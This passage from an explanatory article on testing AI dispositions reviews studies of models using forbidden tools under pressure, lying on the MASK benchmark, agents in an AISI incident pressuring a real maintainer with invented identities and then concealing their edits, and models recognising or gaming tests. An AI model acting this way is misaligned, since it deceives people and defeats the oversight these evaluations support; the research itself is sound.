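The differences between subject areas fit the idea that models learn to avoid particular words and topics. With the alarming names, scores averaged 34.1 per cent in biology, 43.5 per cent in chemistry, 52.8 per cent in self-proliferation and 55.5 per cent in cybersecurity. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may not have taught models to refuse tasks involving self-proliferation, and that extensive training on code may help models find and justify shortcuts in cybersecurity. They acknowledge that they have not established the causes.

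The three models with the lowest scores under the alarming names (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini) had the largest increases when the names changed, though they also had the most room to get worse. A buyer who tested models only with alarmingly named tools would have overestimated how safe these three were. Ordinary software seldom labels a dangerous function so plainly, and a model might take such a label as a sign that it is being tested.

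### How much of the rise came from pressure?

Each message gave a model another chance to use the prohibited tool, and a single use counted. The scores could therefore rise even if the messages had no effect. Suppose that a model has the same probability q of using the tool at each stage, and that the stages are independent. With one stage before the messages and one after each of the twelve, the probability of using the tool at least once is:

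P = 1 − (1 − q)¹³

A model with a 5 per cent chance of using the tool at each stage would have a 49 per cent chance of using it at least once by the end, slightly more than the 46.9 per cent average score that Sehwag and colleagues report for the highest pressure.

We can apply the formula to individual models, using each model's score before the first message as q. For GPT-4o, it predicts 46.5 per cent, almost exactly the observed 46.1 per cent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it predicts 39 per cent, half the observed 77.8 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, it predicts 38 per cent, about three times the observed 12.2 per cent.

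The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that has resisted once in a scenario is probably more likely to resist again. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rise is hard to explain by repetition alone. GPT-4o's is easier to explain that way, but more than 90 per cent of its prohibited choices came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. Testing neutral messages, such as requests for a progress report, would show how much difference the threats and deadlines made. All six kinds of pressure had broadly similar effects, as we would expect if repetition mattered more than content.

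The broken tool also affects what the scores mean. Sehwag and colleagues made the safe tool fail so that the model would have to choose between persisting with it and using a harmful one that worked. This is a reasonable test of whether a model will break a rule when the alternative is failure, but it does not show how often a model would choose the harmful tool if the safe one worked. The 18.6 per cent average before the first message doesn't show this either, because the tool was already broken in those runs.

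A careful employee in this situation would report the fault and stop. Models could do that too, but giving up only triggered the next message. GPT-4o gave up in about half of the stages under the alarming names. Many real managers would accept the first report that the software was broken, and for them the final score exaggerates the danger. Others would keep pushing and could adapt their arguments to the model's replies, whereas the researchers wrote their messages in advance.

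The scenarios were also artificial. Language models generated them, and 54 reviewers with relevant degrees checked them for realism and coherence. Two of the Gemini models and two of the OpenAI models tested had helped to write or check the scenarios. Their scores ranged from 10.5 to 79.0 per cent, so this role did not consistently raise or lower scores. Developers have since replaced the newest models in the study, which date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

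### Lying under pressure

An assistant can also take a shortcut by making a false statement. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to assure the colleague that everyone's hours are changing, although the rota shows that only the colleague's are. If the assistant repeats the claim, it may be lying, or it may have misread the rota. To tell the difference, we need to know what it would have said without the manager's instruction.

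Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to measure honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, contains about 1,500 examples, each about a fact the researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, B.

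They also give the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact, and record its statement, S. If S contradicts B, they count a lie. The honesty score is then:

Honesty = 1 − P(lie)

A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest, so knowing more should not by itself raise its honesty score.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). In a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers explain that other measures of honesty gave slightly weaker correlations. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

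#### Does MASK measure lying?

To check their results, Ren and colleagues used a follow-up designed to remove the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with their classification in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. This supports the claim that GPT-4o had the correct belief available when it said something else. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o intended to deceive, because it could have judged the statement only afterwards, by rereading it and comparing it with what it knew.

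Under the researchers' definition, a liar must intend someone to believe the false statement, but the researchers built this intention into the situations and did not test for it in each reply. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompts fall into six types, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to spread misinformation. A model that complies may just be following an instruction to produce false text, as a speechwriter might. That can still mislead readers, but it differs from lying under deadline pressure.

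The honesty score also counts evasion as honest, as a reader of the forum post objected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of examples, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4 per cent. But no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 per cent of examples, so at least 27 points of that score came from evasive replies or examples in which the model had no consistent belief. Whether evasion is good enough depends on who needs the truth. Declining to invent a statistic for a press release protects its readers, but the colleague needs a clear answer about whether only her hours are changing.

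Part of the problem seems to be that models don't prioritize honesty unless asked to. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the honesty scores of two old Llama 2 models rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points, though both still lied often.

#### Scores for 2026 models

Companies now use versions of MASK in their own safety tests. Anthropic included one in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for that model, 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4 per cent, but some of the gap could come from differences in how the two groups ran and scored the test.

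The improvement has not been steady. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied with some system prompts to assert claims it knew to be false.

Scores from other companies are hard to compare with Anthropic's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a modified version of MASK, and the contents of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* list a test called "MASK-Rectified". A critical post from 2025, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, above the company's own limit of 50 per cent. xAI argued in the model card that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

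xAI also says that it penalises lying and other harmful tendencies during training, partly in situations designed to bring them out. Such training could make a model more honest in general. It could also make it honest mainly in situations that resemble the training, and a good score on a familiar kind of test would not distinguish the two. Ren and colleagues kept 500 of their examples private to help detect models that had adapted to the public ones.

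### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had given seven models a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

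Task pressure was probably part of the cause. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, so unlike the models in PropensityBench, they had no explicit rule against what they did. AISI warns that it observed only a few events under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

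The agent researched the project's maintainers, then tried to win one of them over. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. On this evidence, it used what it learned about people to get past their objections and gave the objections themselves no weight. But it may not have understood that the people were real. AISI's analysis of whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test has so far given mixed results.

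## How to test for a gap between what a system can do and what it does

If the assistant writes a shift notice that ignores the colleague's school run, it may have missed the school run, failed to see that it clashes with the new hours, left it out because nobody asked, or put the manager's wishes first. A tester can start to separate these explanations by repeating the same scenarios with one change each time.

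### The same scenarios under four conditions

Suppose the tester writes 200 requests from managers. In each one, an absent person's viewpoint should change what the assistant does, and the files contain the facts it needs. The assistant handles every request under four conditions, each time in a new conversation so that nothing carries over.

1. The tester asks about the viewpoint directly, for example whether the new hours would cause the colleague any difficulty.
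2. The tester gives the task and tells the assistant to take the absent person's viewpoint into account.
3. The tester gives the task alone.
4. The tester gives the task along with a reason to ignore the viewpoint.

The test should vary the strength of the reason to ignore the viewpoint, from a manager who once grumbled that the assistant raises too many problems to one who threatens to replace it. The results show how much pressure it takes to change the behaviour. Complaints are a better form of pressure than deadlines, because a deadline might also leave the assistant less time to reason.

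The tester must decide in advance what counts as using the viewpoint. Ending the shift before the school pickup or telling the manager about the clash would count, but a line of sympathy would not. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* points out that a capability test often needs only the end result, while a propensity test more often needs the steps that led to it. If the assistant raises the school pickup and the manager overrules it, the final notice may look the same as one from an assistant that never considered the worker, so the tester has to read the whole conversation.

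The test also needs controls in which the viewpoint should make no difference. In one, the staff file still mentions the three o'clock pickup, but the new shift ends at two. In another, the manager only wants to correct the spelling of the colleague's name. An assistant that brings up childcare in every message would do very well on the 200 scenarios but fail the controls.

Another control comes from the multiple-choice tests that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote. They included an option for each extreme of the propensity and one that no strongly biased system should choose, such as one that is worse whatever the system prefers. In the office example, the choices might be to send the bare notice, mention the school run or send the notice to the wrong person. An assistant that often picks the wrong person is probably guessing or confused, so its other choices are weak evidence of its tendencies.

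### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row counts only the scenarios in which the assistant succeeded in the row above.

| Condition | Scenarios counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the viewpoint | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Told to use it | 190 | 171 | 90% |
| Given the task alone | 171 | 114 | 67% |
| Given the task under pressure | 114 | 57 | 50% |

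These are conditional rates. The 67 per cent, for example, is the share of scenarios in which the assistant used the viewpoint unprompted, out of those in which it had both stated the viewpoint and used it when told to. Multiplying the four rates gives the share of scenarios in which it succeeded every time:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.67 × 0.50 ≈ 0.285

The assistant passed all four conditions in 57 of the original 200 scenarios, or 28.5 per cent, but a tester who only asked questions would report a score of 95 per cent. The table also shows that the assistant rarely fails to work out the viewpoint or to apply it on request, so teaching it more about other people would not help much.

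The tester should still run all 200 scenarios under every condition and calculate the conditional rates afterwards. A system can act well on information it reports badly, like the DeepSeek model that played well against partners whose moves it often mispredicted. Dropping a scenario as soon as the assistant gave a wrong answer would hide such cases.

The rates are also approximate. With 171 scenarios, a measured rate of 67 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The 50 per cent rate under pressure is based on 114 scenarios and has a margin of about nine points.

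### Why comparing two averages can mislead

Comparing a published score for answering questions about viewpoints with a published score for acting on them would be easier but less reliable. The two tests would probably use different scenarios, and a difference in difficulty can look like a gap or hide one.

Suppose an assistant can state the viewpoint in 95 of 100 easy scenarios and 60 of 100 hard ones, and always uses a viewpoint it can state. It has no gap. But if a tester asks questions about the easy scenarios and sets tasks in the hard ones, the assistant will score 95 per cent on the questions and 60 per cent on the tasks, which looks like a gap of 35 points.

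Now suppose a different assistant can state the viewpoint equally often but doesn't always use it. The tester asks the questions about the hard scenarios and sets the tasks in the easy ones. The assistant states 60 of the 100 viewpoints in the hard set and uses 60 of the 100 in the easy set. Both scores are 60 per cent, so the gap seems to be zero, even though the assistant failed to use 35 of the 95 viewpoints it could state in the easy set.

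Using the same scenarios for both tests removes this problem. EnactToM does this by asking agents about the household tasks they are performing. The results still need to be matched scenario by scenario. An assistant might state the viewpoint in 60 of 100 scenarios and also act suitably in 60. If these are the same 60 scenarios, it used every viewpoint it could state. But the two groups could share as few as 20 scenarios, which would mean it used only a third of those viewpoints.

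### Repeated trials

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a considerate notice on Monday and a bare one on Tuesday. If p is the chance of success in one trial and trials are independent, the chances over k trials are:

At least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Success every time = pᵏ

An assistant that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, and a 34 per cent chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure is useful for judging whether the assistant can ever do the task, but an office that changes the colleague's hours three times a year, and needs the assistant to consider her each time, should look at the second.

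Repeating each scenario also shows how an average success rate of 70 per cent is spread across scenarios. Another assistant might always succeed in 70 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest. If each scenario were run three times, it would succeed at least once in 70 per cent of them, and all three times in those same scenarios. Its failures would be related to something about the scenarios, which the tester could investigate. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* recommends reporting how much a tendency varies between scenarios and, if it varies a lot, measuring it separately under different conditions.

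Chance variation affects the invented example too. Suppose the assistant had a two-thirds chance of using the viewpoint in each of the 171 scenarios. Some of its 114 successes would then be lucky, and rerunning those 114 scenarios without pressure would produce about 76 successes. Pressure would explain only the further fall to 57. To separate the effect of pressure from chance, the tester should run each condition several times and include a version in which the manager sends a neutral message, a comparison that PropensityBench lacked.

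Rare failures need many more trials. If an assistant handles 100 scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a system that fails that often has roughly a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent trials without a failure:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, an office that sends 1,000 notices a year would send about 30 bad ones. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result covers only situations like those in the test, so 3,000 notices for patient managers would be weak evidence about notices for impatient ones.

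### Four steps to measuring a disposition

The four conditions show where an assistant fails but not how its behaviour would change in other situations. Voudouris and colleagues propose a more general procedure for measuring a capability or a propensity.

1. Define the system, for example as the model alone or as the model with its standing instructions, tools and filters.
2. Hypothesise which features of the situation cause the behaviour to become more or less likely.
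3. Measure those features independently of how the system performs.
4. Vary the features, repeat the trials and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

Arithmetic illustrates the procedure. The behaviour is giving the correct final answer, and the hypothesis is that success depends on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum requires. A tester can count all of these before any system attempts the problem, so the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on which systems fail.

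The result is a curve instead of a single score. Accuracy might fall gradually as the numbers get longer but drop sharply once a problem needs more than eight steps. A buyer could use that information to decide which calculations to give the system.

Their other illustration is honesty under social or practical pressure. A tester would vary how strongly the user justifies the request in moral terms, how urgent or vulnerable the user's situation seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. None of these makes the answer harder to produce, so a change in behaviour would reflect propensity.

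However, in this example Voudouris and colleagues record whether the system gives forbidden practical advice. A system can give such advice truthfully or lie when refusing, so this measures compliance with forbidden requests more than honesty. MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, would suit their purpose better. Voudouris and colleagues present both of their illustrations as sketches and report no results for either.

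For the office assistant, the tester might define the system as the model plus the employer's standing instructions, and hypothesise that complaints from the manager discourage it from raising problems. Earlier complaints are easy to count before the test, but the count may be a poor scale, since the first complaint could matter far more than the fifth. Voudouris and colleagues expect early hypotheses to be partial or wrong. They note that people got better at measuring temperature while holding false theories of heat, because they stated their assumptions clearly enough to correct them.

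### The case for benchmarks and red-teaming

Voudouris and colleagues contrast this procedure with the two usual ways of testing AI systems, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark gives every system the same questions and reports an average. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues argue that neither method measures a disposition. They say a benchmark average mixes different sources of difficulty, while red-teaming covers only a few situations that someone thought of and cannot show how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

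A review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that nearly half tried to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing. Fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons. It can also be unclear whose abilities a test measures. For instance, when researchers test whether an AI system helps a team carry out a cyberattack, the result also depends on the team's size, skill and motivation.

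These criticisms apply mainly to what people infer from the results. Voudouris and colleagues accept that benchmarks and red-teaming are both useful for engineering. Benchmarks take few resources to run, and asking two versions of an assistant the same questions can quickly show that the new one has got worse. If a red team gets the assistant to exploit the colleague's school run even once, the developer knows it can happen and may not need the exact probability before fixing it.

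Mapping a disposition also takes many conversations. Three incentives at five strengths each give 125 combinations. With 200 scenarios and ten repetitions, the tester would have 250,000 conversations to score. The tester can also vary only the features that someone has thought to include. Red-teaming can help by finding unexpected failures, such as an assistant that ignores the colleague only when the request arrives as a spreadsheet. The tester can then vary the format systematically to see how much it matters.

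### Ways a test can go wrong

A prompt may supply the step that the test is meant to measure, as a reminder in SimpleToM could. The direct question about the colleague must therefore be asked in a separate conversation from the one that tests what the assistant does unprompted. A standing instruction to "think about everyone affected" would also supply that step, turning the third condition into the second.

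Scenarios can be too artificial to be informative. If a staff file contains only one sentence, about a child who needs collecting at three, it is almost obvious what the test is about. Real files are long and mostly irrelevant. One way to make a test more realistic is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) examined this method in *EvalDetectBench* and found that replacing up to nine messages did not remove the traces of the model from the original conversation.

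Testers often use another language model to score the results, and its errors can create a false gap or hide a real one. Suppose the assistant writes shorter notices under pressure. A grader that looks for sympathetic phrases will mark those notices down even if the assistant moves the shift to suit the colleague. Where possible, the tester should have a program check something definite, such as the finishing time on the rota. The flipped-conflict test in ELEPHANT needs no grader because it compares one-word verdicts. When only a model can score the results, people should check a sample from every condition, since the grader may be accurate for long notices but not for short ones.

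A model may also deliberately perform worse on a test than it could, so a low score does not always show a lack of ability.

### When a model recognises the test

An assistant that can tell it is being tested might consider the colleague only during tests. Evidence about this is easy to misread because recognising a test, saying so and acting differently because of it are separate things. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses this distinction.

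As training went on, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines a part of o3's training that rewarded success on tasks and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested successive versions of the model for behaviour such as falsifying logs. The share of responses that mentioned the possibility of such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of the training had not included tests of that kind. On tests of capability, the share stayed at zero.

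On both kinds of test, the model also reasoned more about what might earn a reward or who might be checking its work. This increase also occurred in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain it. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown similar increases.

*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a 2026 forum post, describes a related result from the company Goodfire and AISI. The open models OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 share the same training data and differ only in a final stage of reinforcement learning, which lasted about three weeks longer for OLMo 3.1. OLMo 3.1's outputs included mentions of being tested nearly twice as often as OLMo 3's.

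#### How well can models recognise tests?

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly. Each model read transcripts of tests and of real use, and answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to need the result. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every test as more likely to be a test than every real conversation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Three companies had closed models in the study, and each company's newest model scored higher than its predecessors.

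Direct questions may raise suspicions the model wouldn't otherwise have had. Li and colleagues chose this score because the ranking won't change if the questions make every transcript seem more suspicious by the same amount, but they acknowledge that the effect could be uneven. They set out to measure only whether models can recognise a test, not whether models act on that recognition.

The wording of the questions mattered a great deal. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but chose it more than 89 per cent of the time when asked about the conversation's origin. Someone who asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not recognise these tests. The same could happen with questions about the colleague, so the tester should try several wordings before deciding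 that an assistant cannot work out her viewpoint.

In some studies, models spontaneously mention being tested much less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5 per cent of responses under every condition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports rates near zero for most of the open models tested, in scenarios designed to reveal harmful behaviour by agents. It also reports that whether models recognised a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting was. If this holds for office work, choosing requests that a manager would really make will matter more than inventing convincing names and email signatures.

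#### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, the study added a note to the start of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. This may be partly because models took the note as a hint to be more careful, but either way, an assistant that notices it is being tested may behave unusually well.

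Other evidence is less alarming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. These findings are compatible with the result in *Value Leakage*, because telling a model that it is in a test is a stronger cue than the model's own passing suspicion.

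Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour either. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model could win upgrades by giving a safety board false copies of its earlier answers. During training, it reasoned more about possible checks, but its rate of bad behaviour ended close to where it started. A model may also misjudge what the test rewards, for instance by assuming that it should follow instructions whatever the consequences.

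In another of their tests, reasoning about checks and rewards fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of responses between the end of this training and the released model, while bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about being checked.

As a control, the researchers told the model either that a high score would prevent its release or that a low score would. Over training, the model mentioned being evaluated more often only when a high score would prevent its release, so the increase depended on the incentive and not just on being told about an evaluation. The office tester could use a similar control by running each scenario with and without a note that the request is a test, and by reversing what the manager appears to want. If the assistant considers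 the colleague much more often with the note, its ordinary test results probably overstate how often it considers her in practice.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, evaluators may decline to assess it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

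### Inability, inattention and unwillingness

If the assistant cannot state the viewpoint under any reasonable wording of the question, the most likely explanation is that it cannot work out the viewpoint from the files. If it states the viewpoint but fails to use it even when told to, and when given the relevant fact and time to reason, it probably cannot apply what it knows.

If an assistant uses a viewpoint successfully when told to, it has the ability, so its unprompted failures need another explanation. One possibility is inattention, meaning that the assistant doesn't consider the viewpoint because nothing brings it up. Another is unwillingness, which here implies nothing about feelings. It means that the viewpoint is available and prominent, but the assistant still leaves it out when the incentives favour doing so.

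Pressure might distract the assistant from the colleague or make it put the manager's wishes ahead of hers, and the four conditions alone cannot show which. To find out, the tester can add a neutral cue, such as a calendar entry showing that the local school closes at three, and see whether it restores the behaviour. The table uses invented figures to show the percentage of notices that allow for the school run.

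| Condition | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to consider the colleague | 90 | 90 |
| Task alone | 67 | 67 |
| Task with calendar entry | 88 | 68 |
| Task under pressure | 33 | 33 |
| Task under pressure with calendar entry | 85 | 35 |

Without the calendar entry, the two assistants have identical scores. With it, Assistant A does almost as well under pressure as it does when told to consider the colleague, so its failures look like inattention. The entry hardly changes Assistant B's behaviour, which depends much more on the pressure, so its failures point to unwillingness.

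Assistant B also neglects the colleague in a third of cases when there is no pressure. It may treat the manager's silence as a sign that he doesn't want to hear about problems. The tester could have the manager say that he welcomes objections, without mentioning the colleague. If the score rises to about 90 per cent, that supports this explanation.

These results don't rule out inattention, because Assistant B might have ignored the calendar entry completely. The tester could ask about the entry afterwards, but a correct answer would only show that the assistant can find the entry when asked.

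### What internal measurements could add

Measurements of a model's internal activity could help address this doubt by showing what information is present while the model writes. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula for predicting a particular fact from that activity. Heidari and colleagues used probes to study whether six open-weight models recognize tests. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two gave a direction in the model's activity, which they used to distinguish ordinary conversations from test questions.

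In all six models, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. But the probe readings barely correlated with the scores that a grader, GPT-5.4, gave the models' responses for mentioning a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, about what a random direction would give. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses scored zero, though this may be slightly too high because the researchers had told the grader to choose the lower score when in doubt.

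Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activity of four models towards the evaluation side while the models were writing. In the models where this worked as expected, mentions of being tested increased. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes even if it doesn't predict what the model will write about a particular prompt.

A probe can also respond to something other than what it is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes for test recognition mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared everyday chats with benchmark questions, so differences in format could explain some of their results.

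For the office assistant, the tester could train a probe on pairs of staff files that differ only in whether the pickup clashes with the new shift. The pairs should vary in wording and layout so that the probe doesn't learn to recognise a format instead. The tester would then run the probe on the model's activity while the assistant drafts other notices. If the probe detects the clash but the notice doesn't reflect it, the assistant had the information as it wrote.

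That still wouldn't prove that the information affected the decision, because a probe may detect something that the rest of the model doesn't use. The tester would next strengthen the signal and see whether the notices change. If they start to allow for the school run, the signal was probably too weak to affect the draft, which suggests inattention. If they change only when the manager stops complaining, unwillingness is more likely. If they don't change in either case, the probe may have found the wrong signal, or strengthening it may have disrupted the model's writing.

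This kind of test needs access to the model's internal activity. Anyone can get that access for an open model, but only the developer can for most leading commercial systems. An office that buys an assistant will therefore usually have to rely on varying the requests and comparing the notices.
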